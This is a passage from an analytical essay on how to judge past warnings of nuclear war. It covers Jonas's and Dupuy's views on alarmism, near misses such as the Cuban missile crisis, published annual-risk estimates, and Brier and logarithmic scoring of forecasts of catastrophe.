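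Dinneen (2014) reports in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that this reasoning is generally thought to have laid the foundation for the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against a grave harm before they have full proof of it.

Jonas was giving advice about how to act. A government can follow it while believing that war is improbable, just as a family can insure its house against fire without thinking a fire likely. His advice therefore cannot show that Russell's or Snow's forecasts were accurate.

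The rule also gives no clear answer when both courses have a bad prognosis, as in the 1950s. Many people in the West feared that disarmament would leave the world to Soviet tyranny, and the philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1958 of total destruction and total rule as twin dangers. Snow admitted that his own remedy carried risks. Somebody who has to choose between two catastrophes needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely, so the decision again depends on probabilities.

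Defending a warning by its purpose also raises the question of whether the warning needs to be true. Dinneen discusses passages in which Jonas wondered whether an ecological crisis might call for tyranny and for mass deception, like Plato's noble lie. Critics took these passages as a sign of authoritarian leanings. Dinneen thinks Jonas wrote them to alarm his readers, so that they would change willingly before anyone forced them to. This reading is kinder to Jonas, but it makes his warnings harder to score, because a reader can no longer tell which dangers he thought likely and which he mentioned for effect.

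### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy admired Jonas but thought that a warning with an "unless" in it tends to lose its force. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), roughly "for an enlightened doomsaying", he wrote that people usually have enough information about the catastrophes ahead of them but do not believe what they know. If a prophet says that disaster will come unless people act, and they expect to act, they assume the disaster will not happen. It stops frightening them, so they do too little.

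Dupuy liked to retell a story by Günther Anders, a philosopher who campaigned against the bomb and had known Jonas since they were students. Noah is tired of warning people who do not listen, so he dresses in mourning and covers himself with ashes. A crowd asks who has died. He tells them that many people have died, and that they themselves are the dead. They ask when it happened, and he says it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may become false.

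Dupuy proposed that people think about the catastrophe as Noah does, as something already fixed in the future. People ordinarily picture time as a tree, with one trunk behind them and many branches ahead. In what Dupuy called projected time, they instead take a particular future as given and work out what to do from there. His model was French economic planning after the war. The planners published a picture of growth, firms believed it and invested accordingly, and the growth followed. For a catastrophe, he wanted a picture repellent and believable enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident".

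The growth plan is consistent because believing it helps make it true. A prediction of catastrophe is not consistent if people act only when they believe the disaster is coming and their action always works. If they believe it is coming, they prevent it, and if they believe it isn't, they do nothing and it comes, so either belief turns out false. Dupuy knew this, and the words about an accident were his answer. Prevention never removes the danger entirely, so the catastrophe can stay in the future as a fate that some accident may set off. He thought nuclear deterrence worked like this, with each near miss reminding both sides of the danger.

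This keeps the view consistent but makes the idea of fate unnecessary. If a 2% risk remains after people have done all they can, and a 2% risk is enough to keep them trying, then a forecaster can publicly announce 2% and be right. Dupuy could reply that a 2% risk frightens nobody. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology and doesn't make the catastrophe fated.

Venn defined fatalism as the belief that events which really depend on people will happen whether or not people resist them. If Dupuy's catastrophe is fated in that sense, building the ark is pointless. If people could still stop it, saying that it will happen is an ordinary prediction, which becomes false when they do. Dupuy seems to want people to dread the catastrophe as if it were fated and still work to prevent it, and it is hard to see how one belief could lead them to do both. His advice makes more sense as an exercise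 of the imagination, like the "pre-mortem" some companies hold before a project starts, in which the staff pretend that it has already failed and explain why, without having to believe it.

The advice may also be dangerous when applied to war. Noah's warning could not affect the flood, but a rival government would also hear a prophecy of war. As in Merton's example of the two nations, leaders who thought nuclear war was bound to come would have a reason to arm faster, and perhaps to strike first.

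### The defense and the false prophet

The preacher who says that his congregation's prayers saved the world can also use Jonas's defense, and at least one real prophet has made that kind of claim. In December 1954, a small group near Chicago waited for a flood that their leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted for the 21st. *When Prophecy Fails*, by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, reports that when the flood did not come, she announced that God had called it off because the group had spread so much light by sitting up all night. Russell gave his BBC talk on the hydrogen bomb two days later. If the absence of a disaster were enough to vindicate a warning, it would vindicate Martin as much as Russell.

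Three conditions can separate such cases: the warning must have reached people who could do something about the danger, they must have acted because of it, and their actions must have lowered the risk. Martin's followers heard her warning and acted on it, but sitting up all night could not lower the risk of a flood.

The second condition rules out cases in which people would have acted anyway. If Mueller is right that leaders who had lived through the Second World War were already determined to avoid a third, the warnings were unnecessary, even if the leaders read them closely. But the condition should allow for leaders who did not believe the warning themselves. Harel excludes cases in which nobody reacts to the content of a prediction, as when newspaper editors report one only because its author is famous. But a politician who signs a treaty because frightened voters demand it is responding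 to the voters' belief, and the people who frightened them can take some credit.

The third condition is easiest to check when scientists understand the danger well. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and researchers have since calculated how much ozone would otherwise have been lost. The case of the millennium bug is less clear. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and the computers mostly kept working in January 2000, but some countries that had spent much less also had little trouble. Nobody can calculate which wars would have happened without Russell, so for nuclear weapons, judging whether the second and third conditions were met depends on disputed history.

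### Being right to warn and being right about the odds

Even a warning that meets all three conditions may have misstated the danger. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a dam will burst tonight, above a village of 400 people. She should wake them. In general, a warning is worth giving when

p × r × L > K

where p is the probability of the disaster, r the share of the expected loss that the warning would prevent, L the loss if the disaster happens, and K the cost of the warning, including the harm done by false alarms. If everyone in the village gets out, p × r × L comes to 20 lives, and K is a bad night in a school hall.

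If engineers gave twenty warnings like this one, about nineteen of the dams would hold. All twenty warnings would have been justified, and they would also have been accurate if the engineers had said 5%. An engineer who said each time that the dam was certain to burst would have been equally justified in waking the village, but wrong about nineteen of the dams. When the possible loss is as large as a nuclear war, even a very small probability justifies a warning, so most justified warnings of that kind will look like false alarms afterwards.

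Publishing an accurate forecast can also do harm. An analyst who correctly tells depositors that a bank has a one in ten chance of failing may start a run that causes it to fail.

Jonas's complaint about mockery is therefore fair, but it concerns whether the alarmists behaved well, while a track record is supposed to show how far such people can be believed. If the nuclear warnings cut the risk of war from 4% a year to 2%, the warners did a great deal of good, but any of them who had called war almost certain within a few years was still badly wrong. The supporters of the Iraq war who told Tetlock they had made "the right mistake" were also defending the decision when he had asked about the forecast.

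Exaggeration might be forgivable once if it saves lives. But people who have been misled about the odds can't weigh the danger against the drawbacks of acting, and they will probably be less willing to listen to the next warning. It also isn't clear that the nuclear alarm needed exaggeration. The Manifesto's milder wording, which described universal death as a risk, was alarming enough.

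## The view that the danger was real and the case is still open

Some people think it is too early to say whether the warners were right, while those who call the alarm a failed prophecy or a successful warning treat the episode as finished. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, most of the early warnings had no deadline, and 81 years without a nuclear war may not be long enough to show whether a danger of this kind was real.

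This view can sound like an evasion, and sometimes it probably is. Whether it is depends mostly on how high the warners thought the yearly risk was.

### What 81 quiet years can rule out

The annual risk of nuclear war is the probability that one happens in a given year if none has happened before. If the annual risk is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the chance of getting through the 81 years from August 1945 to August 2026 without a war at four levels of risk, and the number of years that would bring that chance below 5%.

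| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Years of peace needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 44% | About 300 |
| 3% | 8% | 99 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 29 |

Somebody who thought in 1945 that the risk was 10% a year had good reason to reconsider by 1974, but somebody who thought it was 1% has still seen nothing surprising.

The same formula gives an upper bound. Setting (1 − p)⁸¹ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3.6% a year. Any higher constant risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record we have, so statisticians call 3.6% a 95% confidence limit. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the risk was below 3.6%, because that also depends on how likely the various levels of risk seemed beforehand.

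The bound is fairly loose, and a later starting date makes it looser. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That gives 71 years and a bound of about 4.1%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, got 8% because they used only the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. They started in 1975 because the warning systems they were studying dated from about then. They admitted that many readers would find even 8% too high to be a useful test.

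Nobody believes that the risk was constant. Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future because he has little idea when the next such month will come. For the past, the years without nuclear war limit roughly the total risk, however it was distributed over time. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war was about 45%. That is almost the same as with a steady 1%, so the record is no help in choosing between the two.

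The assumption that each year's risk was independent is also doubtful. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, so getting through one dangerous year may have made later ones safer, though it could also have made leaders careless.

The selection effect that Cold Button Issues raised changes the upper bound very little, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters about nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction separately. If one war in ten would kill everybody, the upper bound rises only from 3.6% to about 4.0%. Some people would make a larger correction, because even a war with survivors would leave far fewer people to look back on it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to make such corrections.

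### Whether deterrence can last

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022) that nuclear deterrence cannot be kept up indefinitely. He reasons that an event with some chance of happening in each period is almost sure to happen eventually. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 500 years is over 99%. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 39% over the same period and passes 99% after about 4,600 years.

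He says it makes no difference that people cause the danger and partly control it. People in a city with ten murders a year can expect another murder within the decade unless something drastic changes, even though every murderer could have chosen otherwise.

Rendall thinks people resist this conclusion because they treat skill and luck as alternatives, a habit the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has criticized in writing about nuclear weapons. Airline passengers who land safely rightly credit the pilot and the engineers. But planes with good pilots sometimes crash, so every safe flight also depends partly on luck. Likewise, leaders may have avoided nuclear war through real skill and still have needed luck.

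Rendall disputes the view of the strategists Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman that the absence of nuclear war is evidence that deterrence is reliable. If nuclear war is a rare event, he argues, nobody should expect to see one in 75 years. He notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-five chance of going 81 years without one even if the bomb had done nothing to keep the peace.

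"Inevitable" is slightly too strong for the arithmetic. War is nearly certain to happen eventually if the annual risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero, but the risk could also shrink. Suppose it starts at 1% and each year's risk is 98% of the previous year's. The chance that war never happens is then about 61%.

Rendall more or less accepts this. He considers the objection that his argument seems to make war certain whatever anyone does, and replies that nuclear weapons need not be with us forever. New technology could make them harmless, and stable peace could spread as it has within Western Europe. So he claims that war is nearly certain if nothing changes. This forecast is conditional and has no date, like Russell's.

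This gives the early alarmists only limited support. A nuclear war in the year 2400 would prove Rendall right, but it would not vindicate Russell's 1945 warning that people had only a few years to act. A danger that lasts for centuries would also give many generations a chance to deal with it, which makes it hard to see why the generation of 1945 should have been the decisive one.

### Warnings repeated at every step

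People warned of nuclear catastrophe repeatedly for decades, and each time it did not occur. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* defends such people with the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor warns him against 250 mg, and then against 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. None of the doctor's predictions failed, because he said only that the next dose might be dangerous.

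Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed people reasoning about the war in Ukraine the way the patient did. They argued that the worriers were wrong because Putin had not started a world war when the United States sent one new kind of weapon, or the next. He compares a theory in which each new weapon carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon with one in which the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike should multiply the odds on the dangerous theory by 0.98 three times, which lowers its probability only from 50% to about 48.5%. He makes the same complaint about people who dismiss warnings about AI because earlier, smaller models turned out to be safe.

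The early nuclear alarm involves many more than three steps, however. Suppose we start out giving equal odds to two theories, one on which the danger was 2% in each year since 1945 and one on which it was zero. After 81 years without a catastrophe, the probability of the 2% theory should fall from 50% to about 16%, which weakens it considerably but doesn't rule it out.

Nuclear war also lacks the steadily rising risk of the drug example. Any drug is toxic at some dose, so each increase brings the patient closer to a toxic one. Alexander contrasts this with an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections if they win. Nothing makes this more likely with each election, so Alexander would start with a fixed probability and revise it as evidence comes in. If Penny is wrong, her listeners should lose trust in her slowly if she gave a 2%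 chance and quickly if she gave 98%.

Nuclear war seems closer to Penny's case. The world's arsenals grew until the 1980s and then shrank to a fraction of their peak, and it isn't obvious that the danger goes up every year. Alexander's rule therefore supports patience with someone whose warning meant a risk of a few percent a year or less, but not with the CIA director who thought war almost inevitable once China had the bomb.

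### How near the near misses were

Counting years without nuclear war cannot distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1% until centuries have passed, so people on both sides have looked for better evidence. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that lands tails if there is no nuclear war. Every toss so far has landed tails, but he thinks we can also learn from how the coin landed. If it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, heads was more likely than the count alone suggests.

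His example is the Concorde. Until July 2000 no passenger had died in a Concorde crash, which made it look like the safest airliner in the world. But its tires had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In July 2000 a tire burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Studying the earlier partial failures might have led investigators to ground the fleet in time.

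The equivalent for nuclear war is a near miss, an incident that, on some account, could have led to war but did not. The most famous is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, reported that the president put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) collects differing views from other officials involved. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, remembered thinking he might not live out the week. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, estimated the risk of nuclear war at one in a hundred, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

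Kennedy's and Bundy's figures differ by a factor of at least 33, even though the two men had much the same information, so it seems unwise to rely on either. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about nuclear war. People who quote Kennedy's odds as a measurement seldom mention Bundy's.

None of these men knew all the facts. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A member of the submarine's crew later said that the captain, thinking that war might already have begun, ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but that others talked him down. The Soviet Union had also placed battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, and Kennedy and most of his advisers had at first favored air strikes followed by an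 invasion. Also on 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear missiles. Hellman quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who collected many such incidents in *The Limits of Safety*, as saying that the only remaining control over those missiles was the discipline of the individual pilots.

Learning these things later should probably raise estimates of the danger, including Bundy's. Hellman goes further and suggests there was around a 25% chance that the submarine would have used its torpedo, since one of the two officers in the story wanted to. Two officers are a very small sample, and nobody knows what would have happened if the torpedo had sunk a destroyer.

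In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on heightened alert. Historians still disagree about how close the Soviet leaders came to believing that the exercise was cover for an attack. Barrett and colleagues classify the satellite incident as a serious alarm that never reached the level at which leaders would have had to decide whether to launch. The only alarm they know of in Russia or the United States that did reach that level came in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

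### Danger or working safeguards

People dispute whether incidents like these show that the world was in danger or that its safeguards worked. Figures from the American warning system can support either view. When a single sensor reported a possible attack, operators held a conference to check it. If a second sensor seemed to confirm the report, they held a more serious conference, and only after a third stage would the president have had to decide. According to figures used by Barrett and colleagues, operators held 999 conferences of the first kind and six of the second between 1977 and 1983. No American alarm is known to have reached the point where the president had to decide.

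To Mueller's side, this looks like a filter working as intended. It also fits his view that leaders on both sides badly wanted to avoid a major war and would look for reasons not to fight. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the missile site if a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, but when a Soviet missile shot one down and killed its pilot, Kennedy changed his mind.

Sagan's side can answer that it is hard to tell whether a filter that has never failed is reliable or has only been lucky so far. Sagan found that some of the hazards came from the safety arrangements themselves, and that military organizations were slow to learn from their own close calls. Wilson (2013), in *Ward Wilson Wednesdays*, makes the related complaint that American investigators may spend years and millions of dollars finding out what caused a plane crash, while scholars of deterrence have mostly passed over the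 occasions when leaders took reckless steps despite the threat of nuclear war.

Seth Baum, one of Barrett's co-authors, draws a bolder conclusion. Vice quotes him as writing that the absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence works, "but rather that we have been lucky". He is right about deterrence, but the absence of war does not show that we were lucky, because we would also expect it if the danger had been small.

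It helps to split the annual risk into two factors:

annual risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war

A longer list of near misses raises the estimate of how often they happen. But it also lowers any sensible estimate of the chance that one leads to war, because every near miss on the list ended without one. If there have been ten serious near misses, it's very unlikely that each had an even chance of ending in war, because the chance of surviving all ten would have been about one in a thousand. They could each have had one chance in ten, since the chance of surviving them all would then have been 35%. Barrett and colleagues found this effect in their model. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because with fewer harmless alarms on record, the model's estimate of the danger from each one rose.

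The near misses therefore do little to show that the risk was above 1% a year. They are better evidence against extremely low estimates. The submarine incident, for example, makes it hard to believe that the risk of nuclear war in 1962 was one in a million.

### Putting a number on it

Hellman made one of the best-known attempts to turn such incidents into an annual risk. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, Hellman (2012) considers only a crisis over Cuba and divides the path to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. He counted three possible starting events in fifty years, or 6% a year. One was the stationing of American missiles in Turkey, which preceded the 1962 crisis. The others, as *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes them, were a threat in the 1980s to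 blockade Cuba again and the American plan for missile defenses in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the probability of the second step at 33%. He put the probability that a crisis would lead to nuclear use at between 10% and 50%.

Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.2% to 1% chance per year that a nuclear weapon will be used. After allowing for the last step, Hellman compared the risk of full-scale war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, equivalent to 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He regards this as a lower bound because wars could also start in other ways. The method is easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a possible starting event and on a guess about the third step.

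By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years of it. A risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before failing. That leaves 1%, give or take a factor of three. The argument against 10% is sound, but the one against 0.1% rests mostly on intuition. Hellman says that a large majority of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked informally share that intuition.

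Barrett and colleagues studied only one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a disaster. They assigned each branch a rate or a probability, such as the number of false alarms a year, the chance of a crisis at the time, and the chance that a leader would launch. They gave uncertain figures a range and used a computer to draw 10,000 combinations of values from those ranges.

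The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The median falls to 0.3% either if leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis or if both navies credibly keep their missile submarines far from the other's coast, which gives leaders longer to check an alarm. The weakest input is the chance that a leader launches. No leader ever has, so the study used a rule that treats every probability as equally likely at first and then adjusts for the cases on record. After a single safe case, that rule still gives an average chance of one in three. According to the study, the ranges deserve more weight than any particular figure.

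Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1% to 18.5%.

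Participants who gave low figures cited the long record of non-use, the fear of retaliation, better safety mechanisms and the rationality of most leaders, much as Mueller does. Those who gave high figures cited wars and tensions between nuclear powers and the weakening of arms control. The researchers also asked how participants would change their forecasts if a weapon exploded by accident, as Snow had feared, before 2030. About half of the experts would raise their forecast of catastrophe, but roughly 15% of the participants would lower it, because the accident might frighten governments into acting.

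The estimates below are for different events, so a low figure in one row does not necessarily contradict a high one in another. A war that kills 10 million people is rarer than a single nuclear attack.

| Source | Event | Method | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | Ruling out 10% and 0.1% | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | Fault tree | 0.9% (median) |
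| Lugar survey, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 experts | 2.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | Survey | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | Survey | About 0.05% |

Two other estimates fall within this range. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combined several kinds of evidence and estimated the annual risk at about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, and thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

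The many figures near 1% are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of the chance of a crisis from Hellman, and Rendall cites Barrett and colleagues when he says that the annual risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Different forecasters can also disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest.

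In *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out the ways a nuclear war could start but declined to estimate the probability, which they thought would take more analysis than one paper could contain. RAND, an American policy institute, reported that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

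The estimates support only the modest claim that a risk of nuclear war between 0.1% and 1% a year is consistent with the fact that none has occurred and with what historians know about the crises.

### Whether the case can ever close

Each year without a nuclear war lowers the estimated annual risk by an amount that anyone can calculate. This is the reply to critics of the alarm who will object that a case which stays open forever is unfalsifiable. Suppose that someone in 1945 treated every annual risk from zero to 100% as equally likely. After n years without a nuclear war, her estimate for the next year should be 1/(n + 2), which is 50% at the start, about 8% after ten years, and 1.2% after 81. Someone less worried, who started at 1% and adjusted by a similar rule, 1/(n + 100), would now be at about 0.55%. The gap between their estimates has shrunk from a factor of 50 to a factor of about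 two.

Some forecasts can already be scored because their deadlines have passed. In a study from the 1980s that Rendall cites, 44% of a group of students at the University of New Hampshire put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. A 50% chance implies a risk of roughly 5% a year, and no nuclear war occurred in that period. The Lugar survey's deadline passed in 2015 without a nuclear attack. Since its median expert had given only a 20% chance of one, that outcome counts only slightly against the forecast.

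For lower risks the reply works in principle but has little practical use. The woman who began at 50% will lower her estimate after the next quiet year from 1.20% to 1.19%, and one alarming piece of news can easily undo decades of such adjustments. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that before the invasion of Ukraine the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and that it was now playing once for every year of the war. With one bullet in six chambers, that raises the annual risk from about 1% to 17%. Three years at the higher rate would still pass safely 58% of the time, so he has not been shown to be wrong. But if a forecaster can multiply his estimate by fifteen on a judgment about current events, the evidence from quiet years will hardly ever offset the increase.

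The calculation also needs a starting probability, which the early warners did not give. When Russell told the House of Lords in 1945 that the ruin of cities was "a real probability", he may have meant 1% a year or 10%. At 1% the case is still open, but at 10% it closed around 1974. Modern readers could not easily settle which he meant, since people in a 2018 survey cited by Williams and colleagues took the similar phrase "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

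## How to score a stated probability of catastrophe

If Russell had given the House of Lords a probability of catastrophe in 1945, we could score it today. Forecasters commonly use two scoring rules, both from the early 1950s. Each computes a penalty from the stated probability and the outcome, so the lowest total wins. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) compares this to golf.

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A forecaster who gave the event a probability of q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. (Many tournaments double both figures, which doesn't change the rankings.) The logarithmic score takes the negative log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

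Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by saying what she really believes. Suppose she believes the probability is p and says q. Under the Brier score she expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. Under the logarithmic score she expects

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

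The slope of this expression as q changes is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expression is lowest at q = p.

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap without the square, someone who believed the chance of war was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying zero, so she would do better to lie.

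The table gives the penalties for four forecasts of a war in a particular decade. The first two penalty columns apply to every decade since 1945.

| Stated chance of war | Brier, no war | Logarithmic, no war | Brier, war | Logarithmic, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| One in three | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

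If a decade passes without war, a forecaster who said 100% was wrong, and the logarithmic score gives her an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset. The other forecasts are ranked only by how low they were, so a forecast of zero gets a perfect score even if the real risk was one in three. If the risk was one in three in every decade, a forecaster who said so would, in two decades out of three, still score worse than one who always said zero. Her average Brier penalty would be lower in the long run, at 0.22 against 0.33, but one decade would not be enough to show it.

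The Brier and logarithmic rules treat small probabilities very differently. If a war comes, a forecaster who put the chance at 1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and one who put it at one in 10,000 gets 0.9998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic rules for forecasts of human catastrophe.

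### Eight quiet decades

A judge with several decades of evidence can compare two forecasters by the probability each gave the whole record. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who gave war a 50% chance in each decade gave eight decades without war a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. One who said 1% gave them a probability of 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The record therefore favors the second forecaster by about 236 to 1.

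If the more worried forecaster had said 10%, the probability would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the record would favor her rival by only about 2 to 1. A judge would need more than three centuries of peace to reach 20 to 1.

This is the logarithmic score in another form. Over eight quiet decades, the penalties add up to 5.55 for the forecaster who said 50% and 0.08 for the one who said 1%. The difference, 5.47, is the natural logarithm of 236. A classic theorem in statistics shows that no test with the same rate of false positives distinguishes two fully specified hypotheses better than the likelihood ratio does. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this theorem to explain why the plain logarithmic score did so well in some of its simulations, even against rules designed for extreme events. A judge who can't separate 10% from 1% on this record is therefore unlikely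 to do so with a more sophisticated rule.

One war would have been far more informative than all those years of peace. If war had occurred in one of the eight decades and not in the other seven, the record would favor the forecaster who said 10% by about 5 to 1.

### Warnings without a number

The early warners gave no probabilities, so a judge has to supply them, and usually the period they cover as well. *The Franck Report* called nuclear war "likely" if nations failed to control the bomb, and they did fail. Suppose "likely" means 60%. The table compares a forecast of 1% a decade with that 60% spread evenly over three alternative periods.

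| Reading of "likely" | Chance of eight quiet decades | Odds against it, compared with 1% a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% within ten years | 0.07% | About 1,400 to 1 |
| 60% within fifty years | 23% | 4 to 1 |
| 60% within a century | 48% | About 2 to 1 |

The committee's word is the same in every row, so the score depends on the period chosen. A critic can count the word as a serious mistake by choosing ten years instead of the century an admirer might choose. A century seems generous, because the committee was worried about the near future.

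Snow gave a deadline, so unless the test ban of 1963 released him from his forecast, a judge only has to choose a probability for his word "certainty". If it means 100%, his logarithmic penalty is infinite. If the judge decides that nobody uses the word quite literally and reads it as 95%, the penalty is 3.0.

A judge can at least choose the number without reference to the outcome, for example by asking people who don't know the history what they take the sentence to mean. He should do the same for the reassuring sentences of the period. But honest readings of several of these warnings vary so much that any precise score would mostly reflect the judge's choice of number.

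### Grading only the disasters, or only the warnings

People tend to ask who predicted a disaster only after one has happened. Newspapers treated the economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis as exceptionally good forecasters. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official in a case about the failure to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

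If judges look only at disasters, people who always predict disaster will seem the best forecasters. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Under the Brier score, someone who expects to be graded only if war comes has an expected penalty of p(1 − q)², where p is the probability she believes and q is the probability she states. She can reduce that penalty to zero by stating 100%, whatever she believes.

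They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another, the "extremist", knew it too but always added a large constant. Across all outcomes, the honest forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the honest forecaster's 2.12. The effect disappeared when the outcomes were very predictable, but wars are not very predictable.

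If a nuclear war had broken out in 1983, the survivors would probably have remembered Morgenthau as the wisest man of his time.

The opposite mistake is to grade only the periods in which nothing happened. If the real probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is then (1 − p)q², and the best forecast is zero, whatever the real risk. Anyone who grades forecasts of nuclear war since 1945 has only such periods to grade, because no nuclear war has occurred. This is a reason to distrust a ranking that puts the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities on top.

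A list that contains only warnings is unfair in a different way. Imagine a hundred restless volcanoes, each with a 5% chance of erupting this year. One geologist says 5% about each of them, another says there is no danger from any, and five erupt. A list of warnings would include ninety-five from the first geologist that came to nothing, and nothing from the second. But the first geologist's total Brier penalty is 4.75 and the second's is 5. Under the logarithmic score, the second geologist's penalty is infinite.

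A list of warnings can still be a good test of the people who issued them, provided it includes the warnings that came true. Lerch and colleagues point out that choosing cases by what happened distorts the results, while choosing them by what the forecaster said does not. A judge can take every forecast of 10% and see whether about a tenth came true. Mueller's collection can't be used for this test because he picked predictions that had failed, and few of them included a probability.

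### Policies that are usually wrong

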